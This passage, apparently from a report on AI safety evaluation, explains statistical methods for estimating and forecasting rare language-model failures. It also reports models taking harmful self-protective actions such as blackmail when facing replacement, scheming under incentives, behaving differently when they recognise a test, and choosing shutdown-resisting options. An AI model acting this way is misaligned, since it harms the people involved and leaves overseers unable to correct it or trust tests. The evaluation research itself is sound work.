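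*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested, and their results are mixed. In a 2025 experiment, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. A 2026 study of open reasoning models found that the same kind of change had at most a small effect on their answers. The effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so evaluators have to check it for each test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

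### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

Developers and critics often object that adversarial scenarios are too artificial to show how a system behaves in use. Meta's report gives a good example from a test called Agentic Misalignment, in which the model manages email at a simulated company and learns that the company plans to replace it or change its goal. In 234 scenarios, the model can protect itself only by doing harm, such as blackmailing someone. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of them, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta points out that the setting is less realistic because the model has no ethical way to protect its goal.

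The objection is right if someone treats 47.7% as a forecast, because the figure comes from 234 scenarios that researchers wrote to provoke the behaviour, and Meta's assistant did not work as an autonomous email agent at the time. It is also right if neither a user nor an attacker could bring about the conditions, or if the model misbehaved only because it recognised that it was in a simulation where nobody could get hurt.

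The usual reply is that the test shows what the model will do under the stated conditions. This is right when the claim is that the model would never do such a thing, since one confirmed case refutes that claim. The conditions did not force the result, because the model could have accepted its replacement and two other models never did harm. The reply is even stronger when an attacker could create the conditions on purpose, because how rarely they arise by chance then matters little.

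Evaluators can settle part of the disagreement by making the scenario more realistic step by step and recording when the behaviour stops. The independent laboratory Apollo Research tested Muse Spark for scheming, in which a model secretly works towards a goal that conflicts with its developer's. It found limited scheming in realistic settings and much higher rates when it gave the model a strong incentive and favourable conditions for scheming. The two results together are more useful to a developer than either alone because they identify the conditions to keep out of the product.

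## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

Once evaluators have confirmed a failure, the simplest way to estimate its failure rate, or the per-query failure probability of one input, is to count. If the true rate is p and the n samples are independent, the typical error as a share of the true rate (the relative standard error) is

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

When the failure rate p is small, the relative standard error of its estimate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A 10% error therefore requires about 100 failures, which means a million samples at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Halving the error would take four million samples.

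Counting works well for fairly common failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's test of its o1 model, in which a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of the answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 flags, enough to measure the flagged share to within about 8% of its value. The paper also cites a test of 2,800 runs that found no misgrading by a model trained against scheming. By the 3/n rule, that result only suggests a rate below about 0.1%. To measure much lower rates, developers have to get more information from each sample.

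### Sampling from a variant that fails more often

Importance sampling is a statistical method for measuring a rare event by sampling from a source in which it is common. Here the source is a *variant*, a version of the model altered so that it fails more often than the *target*, the model whose rate the evaluator wants to know. The evaluator samples k answers from the variant, grades them, and corrects for the alteration by giving each answer a weight:

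weight = (probability that the target writes this answer) / (probability that the variant writes it)

estimated rate = (sum of the weights of the failures) / k

If the variant writes a certain bad answer 2,000 times as often as the target does, each occurrence in the variant's sample gets a weight of 1/2,000 to correct for this. Suppose a variant of the pharmacy's assistant recommends an overdose in 20% of its answers to a question, and these answers have an average weight of 0.0005. In a sample of 1,000 answers, about 200 recommend an overdose. Their weights add up to about 0.1, so the estimated rate for the target is 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

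A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the evaluator can calculate the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. With any variant that could write every failure the target could write, the estimate equals the true rate on average over many repetitions, but how close a single estimate comes to the true rate depends on the variant.

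Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the error into two parts. Let r be the share of the variant's answers that fail. Let D measure how unevenly the variant has raised the probabilities of different failures, with D = 0 if it has multiplied all of them by the same factor. The square of the relative standard error is then

(1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

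With r = 20% and D = 0, reaching a 10% error takes 400 answers instead of a million. With D = 10, it takes 5,400. A variant that fails very often can therefore need more answers than one that fails less often but whose failures occur in the same proportions as the target's.

### One answer compared with ten thousand

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much an evaluation can miss when it collects only one answer per question. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, StrongREJECT, none of which used tricks to get around safeguards. For each request, they collected the answer each model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. They then drew 10,000 random answers per request from each model, or about 15.7 million in total. A model grader built for the benchmark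 decided which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request even if only one answer in 10,000 was harmful. Like a best-of-ten score, it matters mainly for people who can ask repeatedly and recognise a useful answer.

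The ranking of the models also changed with the number of answers the researchers drew. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers drew few answers, but to more requests once they drew over 1,000. A developer who chose between the two based on a small test could have picked the one that fails on more requests under heavy use.

False flags also add up over 10,000 answers to each request. A grader that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests that the model always refused. The benchmark's grader seems to have been much more accurate than that on Olmo-3-7B, since it flagged none of about 2.6 million answers to the other 257 requests. It may have made more mistakes on models that refuse in a different style, and Angell and colleagues list the grader's errors as a limitation.

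They then tested importance sampling as a way to estimate the same probabilities with less compute. For each target model, they built a family of variants with weaker safeguards by adjusting the model's internal signals, without retraining it. They tried a random mix of settings on 10% of the requests and picked the variant that best reproduced the failures, with each failure weighted by its probability under the target. They also blended each variant with its target so that the blend could produce any answer the target could.

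Estimates from 1,000 answers per request by the chosen variant generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the target. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They found similar reductions on harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, using two models and 20 questions for each behaviour. The reduction was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

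The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 answers contain one on average, so the reference is unreliable. Even ten failures in 10,000 answers are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also left out requests for which the 10,000 answers contained no failure. Some of their estimates are far smaller than any reference they had, down to 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and the experiment doesn't confirm estimates that small.

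### How rewording changes the estimate

Because the estimates take little compute, Angell and colleagues could measure thousands of requests. They asked another model, Grok-3, to rewrite the 313 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each, as different users might phrase them. It refused to rewrite four. Rewriting often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the worst of the 25 rewrites raised Phi-4's probability from about 1 in a million to 19%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 1 in 5,000 to 45%.

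Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect if the estimates are noisy. To check, the researchers took 100 requests and used plain sampling to draw 100 answers each to the original and its worst rewrite. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, so most of the effect is real. Some of it may come from changes in meaning. One original request about a card refund admitted a plan to trick the shop, and the rewrite left that out.

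A per-query failure probability therefore describes one exact wording, and an evaluator who wants a failure rate has to decide how many different questions to cover with a limited budget. Suppose the pharmacy can grade five million answers. It could sample 500 answers to each of 10,000 real questions, or ask five million different questions once each. If the assistant always fails on one question in a million and never on the others, the first plan has about a 1% chance of including a failing question and the second has about a 99% chance. Importance sampling on individual questions is useful when the failures are rare outputs to ordinary questions.

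### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Subset simulation also avoids waiting for rare failures, but it works on the target itself and does not need a variant. Engineers use it to estimate how often structures fail. Like a guided search, it needs a score for closeness to failure, and it climbs towards the failure in stages. If F₁ contains F₂, F₂ contains F₃ and so on up to the failure F, then

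P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₂) × … × P(F given the last stage)

For the pharmacy assistant, the score can again be the dose as a share of the maximum:

1. The tester draws 1,000 questions from the input distribution and finds that the top 10% of doses are above 60% of the maximum.
2. Starting from those 100 questions, the tester makes small random changes to produce 900 more, keeping only changes that leave the dose above 60%. The top 10% of this new set are above 75%.
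3. The tester repeats the step from 75%, and the top 10% are above 90%.
4. The tester repeats it from 90%, and 30% of the answers exceed the maximum.

The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003, and estimating it took 3,700 questions. At that rate, the same number of random questions would produce about one overdose.

The random changes have to preserve the input distribution. If a change would turn a common question into a rarer one, the tester accepts it with a probability proportional to how common the new question is relative to the old one. Without this rule the procedure would still find failures, but it would increasingly sample strange questions, and the product would no longer estimate the failure rate.

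The estimate is also less precise than it appears from the four fractions. If all the questions within each stage were independent, the relative standard error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need about 114,000 questions to match it. But the questions in one stage come from the same 100 starting points and resemble each other, so the error is larger and the method saves fewer questions.

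### RARETRAP

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied subset simulation to language models in a tool called RARETRAP. They studied two behaviours that waste computation. In over-generation, the model writes at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt. In degenerate repetition, it repeats itself so much that a score based on the share of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences reaches 0.99 out of 1. Both behaviours have the graded score that subset simulation needs.

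Small random changes are hard to make in text, because a word has no value slightly larger or smaller than itself. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small second model, the *surrogate*, to turn them into a prompt of 40 tokens. A small change in the numbers then makes a small change in the prompt. Every prompt also has a definite probability, so the input distribution is precise, but the prompts are strings of tokens picked by a formula and do not represent what people ask.

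The researchers tested ten open models on both behaviours, each with two surrogates, for a total of 40 cases. They also tested over-generation in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every case began with 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them produced the behaviour, the researchers reported the plain count and stopped. This happened in 16 of the 40 cases. The abstract's claim that RARETRAP needs "as few as 200 evaluations" comes from these cases, where the behaviour was common and the researchers did not use subset simulation. The other cases took between 1,900 and 3,700 prompts.

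Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting is an example of the full procedure. The longest 10% of its answers to the first 1,000 prompts had at least 878 tokens. The next two stages raised the threshold to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the answers in the last stage reached 20,000. The estimated frequency of answers that long is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached the limit on about 1.3% of prompts, and in nearly all of them it used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no text.

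For open models, Eshra and colleagues switched off random word choice so that each prompt always got the same answer, which their definition of the rate relies on. They ran the two commercial models with the providers' default random settings, so the same prompt might pass a threshold once and miss it the next time. This makes the estimates for those models harder to interpret.

In each of four cases, the average estimate from five runs of RARETRAP fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. The claims about RARETRAP's accuracy are limited to the range of rates that these comparisons cover.

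The choice of surrogate made a large difference. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B over-generated on 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate and on 0.93% when the surrogate was the small model Qwen3-0.6B. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for every model, over-generation rates ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. (The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 0.39%, but its tables include the 0.13% figure.) When the researchers cut the number of random numbers behind each prompt from 200 to 100 in one set-up, two runs on Qwen3-14B used 5,500 prompts each without producing an estimate.

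Eshra and colleagues warn readers to treat the rates as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The 100% rate for Phi-4-reasoning, for example, does not mean that it gives its users 20,000-token answers. A developer can use the rates to compare two models, or one model before and after a repair, if the surrogate and settings stay the same.

### Tests against rates that are already known

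To check an estimator's accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know the true rate. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton created such cases using very small language models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random tokens and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then tested estimators that used much less computation on tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

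Two of the estimators used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, used the model's internal state just before it chose a token. It split each recorded state into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombined parts from different inputs, so a thousand recorded states give a million combinations. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

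Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with 256 tokens for each of eight input distributions and added a new estimator. It resembles subset simulation but makes small random changes to the model's internal state instead of the text. On the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition never returned zero but overestimated the rates, especially the lowest ones. The new estimator was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

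The best estimator depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored mistakes. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their own estimator did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did best because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model might accept that bias, but one deciding which of many failures to repair first might not.

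A sample of 4.3 billion inputs contains only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event, so the "true" rate at that level has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu also point out that their estimator may find internal states that no actual text would produce. Their largest model had four layers, and they estimated the probability of a single token, which is a much simpler event than a harmful answer.

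Yang and colleagues tested somewhat larger models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion, on more than 300 events with rates as low as 1 in a billion. They kept the prompt fixed and estimated how often the model's random choice of words would produce the event. To make the variant, they retrained the target in small steps, pushing it towards the event and pulling it back whenever the weights became too uneven. This needs no examples of the event, which helps when nobody has seen it happen.

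The easiest events to verify were those in which the model produces particular tokens. For these events, at rates below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, retraining included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, so one estimate in twenty was wrong by a factor of about 16 or more. The estimates are accurate enough to distinguish 1 in 10 million from 1 in a billion in most cases, but not to tell whether a repair has halved the rate.

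### Failures that the variant never shows

Importance sampling can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the pharmacy assistant recommends an overdose in 1 of 10,000 answers to a question. Half of these overdoses come from confusing pounds with kilograms and half from counting an ingredient twice. The variant makes the first mistake in 20% of its answers but the second in only 1 of 100,000. The table shows what each mistake contributes.

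| | Rate in the target | Rate in the variant | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses units | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.00025 |
| Counts an ingredient twice | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 5 |

In 99% of runs of 1,000 answers, the second mistake never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true rate. In the other 1%, it appears once and adds 5/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 50 times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over many runs, but any single estimate is unlikely to be close to it.

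Evaluators often check for uneven weights with the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Two hundred failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 200. If one failure weighs as much as the other 199 together, the effective sample size falls to about 4. This check would catch the 1% of runs with the huge weight but miss the problem in the other 99%. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to guide their retraining, but acknowledge that observed weights cannot prove that the variant covers unobserved failures.

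Long answers make uneven weights more likely, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the target gives each token a probability 2% higher than the variant does, the ratio is 1.02 for one token and about 380 for 300 tokens, and an agent that works for hours may write many thousands. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to long conversations but tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering.

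In an October 2026 paper, Reichherzer and colleagues found evidence of the problem with missed failures. Their method, ALE, applies to a failure that a developer has tried to remove by fine-tuning. They run the original and fine-tuned models side by side and generate answers from a blend of the two that reverses the change and then goes further, until the failure is common. In their main example, they had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing, and a failure meant that it wrote an ordinary comparison instead.

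Two thousand runs of each version typically contained no failures, which was too little data to determine whether the fine-tuning had helped. Determining that by counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand runs. ALE first scans blends of different strengths without grading the answers, then picks a strength at which failures should be common but their rate still rising steadily. At the strength chosen in the example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed.

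The method uses these failures to estimate the failure rate in two ways. One is importance sampling. The other assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the strength of the blend, and extends the line back to the fine-tuned model. Pernice and Aranguri earlier fitted such a line through several graded batches, but ALE calculates the slope from the token probabilities of the failures in one batch.

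A small error in the slope matters because the line is long. In the example, the chosen blend lies 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model. If the logarithm (base e) of the rate fell by 1.6 per step, the 12% rate would shrink to about 1 in 55,000. If it fell by 1.8, the estimate would be a third of that. Reichherzer and colleagues say that trusting such a line would normally be considered reckless, and that part of its success in their first example was luck.

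In 37 of 41 tests, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the median ratio between the two was close to one. The estimates used up to about 1,000 graded answers and covered rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling was more accurate on short code, where the failure took a single form. On longer functions, failures took several forms, and the blend did not always reproduce them. Importance sampling sometimes missed by a wide margin there, and the straight line was more accurate. An evaluator who doesn't know how many forms a failure takes could calculate both estimates and treat a large gap between them as a warning.

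### Graders' mistakes in a weighted sample

False flags are still a problem when the variant fails often. In the first example, 80% of the variant's answers are good, compared with 99.99% of the target's, so good answers have an average weight of about 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags one good answer in a sample of 1,000, that error adds about 0.00125 to the estimate, more than twelve times the true rate of 0.0001.

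People can again fix this by reading the flags, starting with those that have the highest weights. A sample of 1,000 contains only about 200 flags. A flag with a weight of 1.25 among failures with weights near 0.0005 is either a grader's mistake or a kind of failure that the variant rarely shows, and either would change the result.

### What each method requires

The estimators differ in which rate they measure and in how much access and prior knowledge they need.

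| Method | Rate it estimates | Access to the model | What the evaluator supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Failure probability of one query | Internal signals | Examples that contrast the behaviour with its absence |
| Yang and colleagues | Failure probability of one query | Ability to retrain it | A training signal related to the failure |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Failure probability of one prompt, or the average over a set | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning that made the failure rarer |
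| Parulekar and Liu | Rate over a distribution of inputs | Internal signals | A single token that counts as the failure |
| Eshra and colleagues | Rate over a distribution of inputs | Prompts and answers only | A score for how severe each answer is |

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model is limited to RARETRAP or plain counting. The provider's filters can also interfere. Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety filter blocked 73% of RARETRAP's first prompts, and the search moved towards prompts that passed the filter.

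RARETRAP also needs a score that rises as an answer gets closer to a failure, which many serious failures lack. In Yang and colleagues' example, an agent either deletes important data or doesn't, and there is no obvious way to measure how close it is to doing so. In principle, the ideal score is the chance that the run will end in the failure, given what the agent has written so far. At the start of the run, that score is the failure probability the evaluator set out to measure. Calculating it means adding up every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens.

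## Forecasting failures at a scale larger than the test

The probability that a query causes a failure is a graded measure of risk, even when the failure either happens or doesn't. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to forecast how likely the worst query is to cause a failure when a model receives hundreds of times as many queries as the test contained.

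### Extending a line beyond the test

The method has five steps:

1. The tester draws queries from the input distribution and measures the per-query failure probability p of each one, for example by sampling many answers.
2. The tester converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, the tester estimates the share of all queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, this share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
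4. The tester fits a straight line to these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share on the other.
5. The tester extends the line to rarer queries. The score that one query in 100,000 exceeds is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

A line through the raw probabilities would eventually pass 100%. The score grows without limit as p approaches 1, so every point on a line through the scores converts back to a valid probability.

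The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. For most distributions, the average of many independent draws tends towards a bell curve, and the highest draw tends towards one of three standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, arises when high scores become rarer at a roughly steady rate. If 1 query in 100 scores above some level and 1 in 1,000 scores above a level one step higher, then 1 in 10,000 scores above a level two steps higher. Plotting the logarithm of the share of queries above each score against the score gives a straight line.

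The theory does not guarantee that a model's scores follow the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues argue for the pattern by analogy with training, where a language model's average error falls along a similar curve as computing increases. The line forecasts too little risk if very high scores are more common than the pattern predicts, and too much if the scores have a ceiling.

Let S be the share of queries that score above ψ. The fitted line is

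ln S = aψ + b

where the slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Setting S to 1/n, the share that corresponds to the worst of n queries, gives −ln n = aψ + b, and therefore

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails 1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 fails 10% of the time. A line through these two points has a = −3.32 and b = −9.68. In this example, −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in queries:

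| Queries | −ln p of the worst query | Score | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | −0.83 | 10% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.15 | −0.14 | 32% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 56% (forecast) |

The paper's formula for ψ(n) appears to have a minus sign in front of b. With that sign, the formula would give a forecast of 99.7% for 10,000 queries and would not reproduce the measured 1% at 100 queries.

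### Three quantities to forecast

Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest failure probability of any of the n queries. It matters most when someone could find that query and use it repeatedly.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The tester finds the number of queries at which the line reaches the threshold. In the example, the line reaches 50% at about 54,000 queries, so about 1 query in 54,000 fails more often than not.
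- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if each of the n queries gets one answer. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the formula for a clean test with a different p for each query.

Aggregate risk can be high even if each query looks safe. If 3,000 queries each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. To calculate this chance for a large deployment, the researchers draw n failure probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for the rarest ones.

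### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 different queries that tried to get the answer. The researchers mostly measured the probability that a model would reply with one particular sentence, because this takes a single calculation instead of thousands of samples. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both before and after safety training.

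For worst-query risk, they made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked it against the true worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The baseline method fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, so it relied mostly on typical queries. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Error of the straight line | Error of the bell curve |
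|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but a minority of very large misses raises that average, and 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. Because the probability of one exact sentence is tiny, the average errors were below two percentage points in absolute terms. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries cut the straight line's error from about 2.0 to 1.3 but barely changed the bell curve's.

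In *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The 72% figure covers all the test and deployment sizes.

The straight line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Even a perfect line would underestimate it about 63% of the time, because the chance that none of n queries exceeds the level that one query in n exceeds on average is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. The straight line's forecasts therefore tended to be too high, which is the safer direction for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

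A model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings, so the probability of any one wording misses most of the risk. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key term as a failure. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure rate among up to 10,000. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. When no test query failed more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases. An answer that contains a key term may not be useful to an attacker, so the experiment measures harm only roughly.

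### Misaligned choices and red-team budgets

The same researchers applied the method to models that are not under attack. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives its assistant) for fields such as sales, medicine and law. They then gave the model 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. One asks whether it would accept or resist a temporary shutdown. They defined a system prompt's failure probability as the chance that the model chose the misaligned option.

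The forecasts of the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points, on questions where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above 50%, which is where a forecast is most needed. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions. The researchers also warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

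A red team can use the forecasts to divide its budget. In the experiment, a tester could write more queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. The tester tried a small batch from each model, fitted a line to each batch's results and chose the model with the higher forecast. The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. They were right 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, so wrong choices often lost little.

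### Why the line can miss

Ten points from one test are little data for a forecast. In the worked example, if the tester had measured the worst of 1,000 queries at 5% instead of 10%, the forecast for 100,000 would have fallen from 56% to 28%. A tester who samples 100 answers to a query with a true failure probability of 10% will count five or fewer failures about 6% of the time. Using ten points instead of two reduces the effect of such errors, but the choice of test queries still matters. The error halved when Jones and colleagues averaged their forecasts of behaviour frequency over 1,000 randomly drawn test sets, but a developer normally has only one test set.

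The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real use. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past usage or a small beta test, and a developer could also replay past conversations with the new model. Neither approach accounts for users changing their behaviour when the model changes. A forecast for the worst of 100,000 random queries also does not limit what an attacker can find by searching, because each of the attacker's attempts builds on the last.

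Even when test questions come from the same distribution as real ones, a small test can miss a rare kind of question. Suppose one pharmacy customer in 5,000 asks about a syrup sold in two strengths, and the assistant gets half of those answers wrong. A test of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of including no questions about the syrup. The ten highest scores will then come from other questions, and the line won't reflect the syrup questions. Among 100,000 customers, about 20 will ask about the syrup, and about 10 of them will get a wrong answer.

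*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast's error into parts. One is sampling error, which with ten points makes forecasts too high on average. Another is any curve in the trend beyond the scale of the test, which can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test leaves out a kind of query, the forecast is too low.

They then tested the method on 85,601 ChatGPT user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. For each of eleven open models, they measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, then used 44 test prompts to forecast that probability for the worst prompt in a larger set. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, typically by a factor of between 5 and 246 at each model's worst deployment size. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones. The test was demanding because 44 prompts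 is a small sample and the researchers reported the worst deployment size for each model.

In a separate analysis of a similar offensive-word measure on one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 and 25,000. A developer therefore cannot assume that forecasts will err on the safe side by being too high, as they mostly did in the Anthropic experiments. Those experiments may have differed because a single model wrote all the queries on a subject from the same instructions, so there were probably fewer rare kinds of query to miss.

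None of these experiments compared a forecast with failures recorded in actual deployment. Jones and colleagues simulated deployment with more generated queries, because checking a forecast at full scale would take millions or billions of queries. The WildChat test used real prompts, but people had written them for a different system. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure the probabilities with less computation. They predicted the worst-query risk on 70% of their 7,725 reworded requests from the other 30%. The predictions were close, but the unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both sets.

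Jones and colleagues propose that developers keep forecasting after release. A developer could recalculate the line from real queries every week, check whether the newest high scores still fall on it, and estimate how much longer the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely. This would account for gradual changes in what users ask, but developers would get no warning of a new kind of query before it first appeared.

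### Training a model to fail predictably

If the shape of a model's tail makes forecasts unreliable, a developer can try to change it. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until a forecast from a small test is accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a set of queries into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far the highest scores in the larger set are from that line, and adjust the model to reduce the gap.

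A model can also make its forecast more accurate by becoming more dangerous. In one trial with no safeguard and a fixed split, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore block any adjustment that would directly raise a query's risk.

The experiment used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts that tried to extract the password were far more effective than the rest, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them. Training with the method reduced the typical forecast error from a factor of nearly 60 to a factor of less than 2, while ordinary safety training improved the forecast much less. Both kinds of training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and few developers need an accurate forecast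 of a probability that small.

In a second setting, where an agent crossed a grid while avoiding traps, training for predictable failures improved the forecast about as much as training the agent to perform better. With a statistical correction to the forecasts, training for predictable failures did about twice as well.

A version of the method that limits how far each query's risk can move gives a more useful test. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. It lowered the highest probability of an offensive reply only about 50-fold, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. An earlier attempt on the same kind of prompts produced models that replied mostly with asterisks, and the researchers do not count its improved forecasts as evidence.

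Training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. The password score depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could lower it by revealing the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies each from a trained and an untrained version of a larger model. The untrained version leaked the password in 388 of its replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token, while the trained version never leaked it. A developer who uses this kind of training needs a similar check, with a measure that was not used in training.

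## Whether adversarial testing finds what ordinary testing misses

Forecasts go wrong when the test leaves out a kind of query that later turns up in use. An evaluator can try to cover the missing kinds by searching for dangerous queries or by testing more ordinary ones. Suppose the pharmacy can grade 100,000 answers before it releases a new version of its assistant, and must decide how to divide them between the two methods.

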